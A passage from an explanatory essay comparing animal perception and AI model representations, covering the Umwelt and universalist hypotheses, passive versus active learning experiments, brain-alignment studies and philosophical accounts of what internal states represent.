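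Further training on ratings is one way to investigate this. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which training models on some of the human ratings of sense and action substantially improved their performance, and suggests that the training may have changed how the models arrange meanings. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) discusses such training as an alternative to collecting large amounts of data from other modalities. If a model improves on words whose ratings it has not been given, it must already have had information relevant to the answers, perhaps because words for things people handle occur in similar sentences. In that case, its earlier errors came more from giving that information too little weight than from lacking it, as in the petal example.

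Newer models still differ from people when they choose which features to mention. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in earlier experiments. People often mention feelings, social situations and bodily experiences. The models' properties correlated with people's at 0.37 at most. Their explicit ratings matched people's more closely, especially for larger models. The paper also reports internal features in Google's Gemma models that corresponded to sensation, inner states and social life. A model can evidently represent the bodily side of a concept without mentioning it unprompted.

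### Learning by acting and by watching

An AI experiment can give two learners exactly the same input, which is almost impossible with animals. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney modelled such an experiment on the carousel kittens. Two networks used the same method to learn Atari video games from the same stream of pictures, actions and scores, but only one of them chose the actions. When the researchers let the other network play, it did far worse than the first in most games.

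The passive network failed because it could overrate a move its partner seldom made, and it could not correct the error by trying the move itself. It had information about every action its partner took, so the missing connection between movement and vision that affected the mice cannot explain its failure. Acting gives a learner evidence about its own mistakes, and the network did much better when it could generate even a modest share of the data itself.

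Like the kittens' failure on the cliff, though, this was a failure of behaviour. A network can recognise the objects in a game and still misjudge what to do about them. *Learning Sparse and Meaningful Representations Through Embodiment* (Viviane Clay, Peter König and colleagues, 2021) examined a network's internal representations instead. An agent that explored a three-dimensional game for occasional rewards formed stable representations of things such as doors without being given labels for them. Its representations differed from those of networks trained without acting. But the agent had learned to earn rewards, while the other networks had learned to reproduce or classify pictures, so the difference could be due either to the agent's control over its actions or to its different goal.

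Watching can teach more than the Atari result suggests if the learner watches someone competent and can act later. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only by imitation, without letting them act. The experts they imitated ran experiments to find out what caused what, then used the answer. When the agents could later act, they ran their own experiments and discovered causal links that had never appeared in their training data.

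V-JEPA 2, the video model that did well on pictures of galaxies, is a larger test of what a system can learn by watching. Its developers at Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about anyone's actions. In 2025 they froze what it had learned and trained a second network on top of it, using less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and its movements. The system could then plan how to pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings. The categories it had formed by watching were good enough to act on, and it needed comparatively little robot data to learn how movements change the scene. The carried kittens may have been in a similar position when they learned to avoid the cliff after two days of walking freely.

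## What the animal evidence predicts for AI

A learner's body and goals, like its senses and data, limit what it can find out and what it has reason to track. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) use these kinds of limits to explain why representations align at all. They hypothesize that a system's Umwelt determines its representations, so two systems align where their constraints overlap and differ where they don't. An animal's constraints include its surroundings, senses, means of acting, goals and energy supply. A neural network's include its architecture, training data and training objective.

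The rival view, which Bosch and colleagues call Universality, is that all capable systems approach a single best representation of the world. If so, a difference between two systems means that at least one of them still has something to learn. On the Umwelt view, both may already suit their circumstances. Sharp eyesight, for example, takes a lot of brain tissue. A human brain would have to be about ten times larger to process the whole field of view in as much detail as the centre. An animal that only needs to notice the blurred shape of a predator in time would gain little from sharper eyesight, so its blurred vision already suits its needs.

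This strict form of universality is a stronger claim than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues exempt special-purpose systems and inputs that carry different information, so a bee's insensitivity to red does not contradict their hypothesis. The remaining dispute is about capable systems whose inputs overlap.

### Differences between species, people and networks

Bosch and colleagues argue that differences between systems are too orderly to be errors. Bogong moths have visual neurons that act as a star compass, and migratory birds detect the Earth's magnetic field. Bosch and colleagues cite work implying that more distantly related species will have less similar representations. That pattern fits their hypothesis, but close relatives share genes as well as ways of life, so either overlapping constraints or common descent could explain it.

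People's representations also differ with experience. Learning to read can produce a brain region that responds to written words, and a childhood spent playing Pokémon can produce one that responds to its characters. Standard image classifiers rely more on texture and less on overall shape than people do. Networks trained on different tasks form different representations.

Some of the evidence from networks gives the hypothesis less support. Bosch and colleagues note that networks also differ when only their random starting values differ. Those networks have the same architecture, data and objective, so their differences look more like the accidental variation that Universality predicts than like adaptations.

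Bosch and colleagues explain the level of agreement among today's models by pointing out that nearly all of them share a human-centred Umwelt. Their images and categories come from people, and their designs borrow from human vision. Agreement among such models might show only that researchers have found one cluster of similar systems. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, since developers often try to imitate human reasoning. *Back into Plato's Cave* finds that image and language models agree mainly on coarse structure, and describes this result as a set of overlapping Umwelten.

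The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis allows for universal categories. Bosch and colleagues concede that echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers can all reveal solid, impassable objects, and they find it plausible that all animals share some basic features like this. They disagree with universalists about how common and important such features are, and why they exist. The pattern in animals, with a few shared categories and many differences, therefore fits both their view and Huh and colleagues' version of universality.

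When two very different systems agree, researchers can usually find a constraint that both share and use it to explain the agreement. The overlapping-constraints hypothesis therefore makes a testable prediction only if researchers specify the overlap before they measure the alignment.

### Why a frog may be a poor guide

Universalists can reply that animals with few goals and small brains tell us little about general learners. This reply draws support from a debate about whether evolution favours accurate perception. The psychologist Donald Hoffman has argued that it favours perception of what things are worth to an animal, which can differ greatly from how they are. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, discuss the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. The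 frog also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresher pools. Suppose that there are four levels of salinity:

| Salinity | Do eggs hatch? | Is there good food? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (freshest) | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 (saltiest) | No | No |

If only eggs mattered, the frog could treat levels 1 and 4 as the same, although they are at opposite ends of the scale. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* proves that almost none of the possible ways to assign a single payoff to states of the world preserve an order such as that of salinity. However, the proof counts every possible assignment equally, and real payoffs may be more regular.

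The result changes if the frog also needs food, because a frog that confuses levels 1 and 4 will sometimes go hungry. Berke and colleagues simulated the evolution of perception in agents with different numbers of independent goals. As the number of goals grew, the difference between perceiving usefulness and perceiving the world accurately disappeared.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, gives a mathematical explanation. Suppose that *f*(*a*) is the value of state *a* for a task *f*, such as laying eggs. The distance between two states is then

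*D*(*a*, *b*) = the average over tasks of (*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*))².

If an animal has enough distinct percepts, the best fixed perceptual system separates every pair of states for which *D* is above zero. If "yes" counts as 1, "no" counts as 0, and both tasks are equally important, levels 1 and 4 are ½ apart. Every other pair is at least that far apart, so the frog needs four percepts.

A frog with only two percepts could group the pools by whether eggs hatch or by whether there is food, but not both, and it would do equally well overall with either grouping. Two species of frog could therefore settle on different groupings, as the Umwelt view predicts. With four percepts, both species would make the same four distinctions. The example supports the universalist reply, since the species disagreed only because their capacity was limited.

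The theorem does not guarantee shared representations, though. An agent can lose a distinction that none of its tasks requires without performing worse, so agents with different sets of tasks may still keep different distinctions. Dalla Riva presents the result partly as a mathematical account of the Umwelt. The names of the percepts are also arbitrary, and the theorem does not place level 1 closer to level 2 than to level 4, so two frogs could make identical distinctions and still have different similarity spaces.

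Perception must also stay the same whatever the animal is trying to do. An image model with fixed weights and no instructions meets this condition better than a language model, whose internal response to a sentence can depend on the instructions before it.

Bosch and colleagues doubt that more capacity would remove the differences between species. They expect a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not acquire human representations, because its other constraints would remain. They allow that an enormous model might contain every Umwelt at once, but it would then need some way to select the relevant part, and only that part would resemble any particular animal.

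### Changing one factor at a time

The two views are easiest to tell apart when only one factor changes. The universalist column below follows the qualified version of universalism that Huh and colleagues defend.

| What changes | Example test | Umwelt view predicts | Universalist view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Compare a sonar-only model with a text-only model on the same rooms | Agreement on obstacles and layout, with other differences persisting in better models | Growing agreement on everything that both inputs record |
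| Task | Train one network to find routes and another to identify materials, using the same video | Different representations, each suited to its task | Differences that shrink as both networks take on more tasks |
| Data source | Train the same network on street, satellite or microscope images | Separate clusters | Partial agreement that grows as each collection becomes more varied |
| Capacity | Enlarge two models and change nothing else | More agreement only where other constraints overlap | More agreement, up to the limit set by shared information |

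A single alignment score would rarely be enough to decide between these predictions. Under both views, a sonar model and a text model should align poorly at first, because a room's echoes and its written description share little information. It would be more useful to measure whether alignment keeps rising as the models improve. Comparing the sonar model with a camera model as well would help show how much of the result came from human language.

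No experiment described so far has made the sonar comparison, and Bosch and colleagues say that echolocation and smell need more study. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test of data source and capacity. The researchers trained three copies of one network without labels, each on 10 million images. One copy learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. The researchers tested how well each network's responses to photographs predicted the brain activity of people looking at the same photographs.

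Training made all three networks more like the brain, so even the network trained on pictures of cells learned something useful about scenes. But the network trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best, in both early and later visual areas. This favours the Umwelt view, but the test gave that network an advantage because the people were looking at the kind of picture it was trained on. Comparing the three networks with one another on all three kinds of image would be fairer.

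Raugel and colleagues also found that increasing the network's size about fiftyfold, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, raised its average correlation with brain activity only slightly, from 0.096 to 0.107. Other results conflict. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that image models that generalise better are more like one another and more like human visual cortex. In *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), the larger model did not fit human brain responses better in any matched comparison, and in one it did worse.

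Research on language models is similarly divided. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and concluded that larger models tend to match the brain better. But in one of those studies, Lin and colleagues found that this advantage shrank or reversed after they allowed for larger models' longer vectors. The evidence on training tasks is also mixed. Training on many kinds of instruction improved the match by an average of 6 per cent in one comparison of 25 models, but another study found no significant benefit among models of the same size.

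In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested how well networks predict the responses of mouse neurons. They started with a deep network of the kind used to model primate vision, which named the objects in 72 per cent of test photographs but scored only 26 per cent at predicting mouse neurons. Training it on blurrier images, closer to what a mouse sees, raised that score to 33 per cent. Training it to tell individual pictures apart instead of naming objects raised the score to 38 per cent, and using a shallower network raised it to 41 per cent. Each change made the network worse at naming objects, and the final version named only 16 per cent correctly.

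Becoming better at a human task therefore did not make a network more like a mouse. That supports the Umwelt view, but universalists can point out that training without labels also produced the more general representation, which transferred better to new scenes and to a task where a simulated rodent had to find its way to rewards. Nayebi and colleagues describe mouse vision as a lightweight general-purpose system and primate vision as more specialised for categories, which suggests that a small brain does not always have a narrow representation.

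### How evolution differs from training

Even where animals clearly share a category, the process that produced it differs from the training of an AI model. Evolution rewards survival on limited energy, while most large models learn by predicting missing or later parts of their data. An animal can ignore a regularity that never affects its survival, but training pushes a model to learn anything that improves its predictions. This suggests that models will have more information in common than animals do. However, training also rewards a model for keeping details specific to one modality, such as the wording of a caption. An animal that has to save energy has more reason to discard such details. If the need to save energy led animals to form shared abstractions, those abstractions may be less prominent in models.

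Large models also perform a much wider range of tasks than most animals, so differences between insects are weak evidence against convergence among general-purpose models. When species with few tasks share a category, a learner with more tasks should have reason to learn it too, but only if the category is useful for its own tasks. Answering questions, writing software and describing pictures are all human tasks, so they may lead models towards a human-like representation instead of a universal one.

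Human influence is even greater in text, because the people who wrote it had already chosen the categories. Language models should therefore share more categories with people than we would expect from the animal evidence alone. Their agreement with people is also weaker evidence about which categories come from the structure of the world.

One AI model can also receive many modalities, including some that no animal has. A missing sense limits how much learners can share. Adding sonar or ultraviolet images would raise that limit, so models with many inputs could end up more alike than animals are. But agreement within one such model would be weak evidence about whether separate learners agree, as with the network trained on paired echoes and pictures.

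The evidence also differs, because researchers mostly infer an animal's categories from its behaviour and a model's from its vectors. Systems can behave alike without having similar representations, or have similar representations without behaving alike. *Back into Plato's Cave* cites experiments in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations did not match. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represented their inputs similarly but differed in their reasoning. Their representations were most alike on hard problems, where the reasoning failed. Untrained models were even more similar to one another than trained ones were, so much of the similarity came from the models' shared design.

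Evidence that bees and people both respond to number gives little reason to expect a high alignment score between two AI models. It is better evidence that both models could pass a test of number. Recordings from neurons in animals such as crows can be compared more closely with a model's vectors. Researchers could also give models the same transfer tests they give animals.

### What an alignment score leaves open

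A high alignment score would still not show that two systems represent the same thing. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person has made no mistake about the horse. A theory of representation has to explain why the state means "dog" and why its response to the horse is an error.

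The electric fish took capacitors as well as midge larvae, so a fish's internal state could represent larvae, food or the electric colour that larvae and capacitors share. An alignment score might show that the fish represents capacitors and larvae similarly, but it could not show whether that was a mistake.

One answer, which philosophers call teleosemantics, is that a state represents what it has the function of detecting. The state helped the fish's ancestors survive by leading them to food such as larvae, so treating a capacitor as food is an error. Teleosemantics usually bases function on evolutionary history, which an AI model doesn't have.

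Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment raises the same difficulty. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of a person. The copy has no evolutionary history, so on the usual account its thoughts would be about nothing. Landau and Keren favour a reply from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback can also give internal states a function. Swampman's states would then acquire content as he learned from success and failure.

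On Shea's account, training could give a model's states content too. If an image classifier has learned from labelled pictures to call dogs dogs, that training sets a standard by which its response to the dark horse is wrong. Content is harder to determine for a language model that has learned only to predict text, because a state that helps it predict the word "dog" could represent dogs or only how people write about them.

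Landau and Keren conclude that alignment supports the modest claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. To justify a stronger claim, researchers would need to identify which internal states carry the content, how the rest of the model uses them, and how they contribute to its successes and failures. The last two matter because a system can contain information without using it as a concept. The Transmitter's *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?* gives the example of the stretch reflex, which responds when a muscle lengthens without needing to pass that information to other parts of the nervous system.

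Finding a matching pattern is therefore not enough to read a model's concepts in human terms. If a state in a model seems to correspond to "dog", a researcher could check whether dark horses, wolves and toy dogs also activate it, and whether changing it alters the model's answers about barking and leashes as well as its use of the word. If the model treats wolves as dogs, the Umwelt view suggests that this may be a stable feature of its concept that further training might not remove.

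Human labels are most likely to fit models that learned from human text or pictures. In a model trained only on sonar, a label such as "obstacle" might fit well, while other states might have no close human equivalent. A label can also work in familiar conditions and fail elsewhere. Someone who labelled the fish's state "larva" would predict much of what the fish eats in a river, but would be wrong about what it eats in a tank with capacitors.
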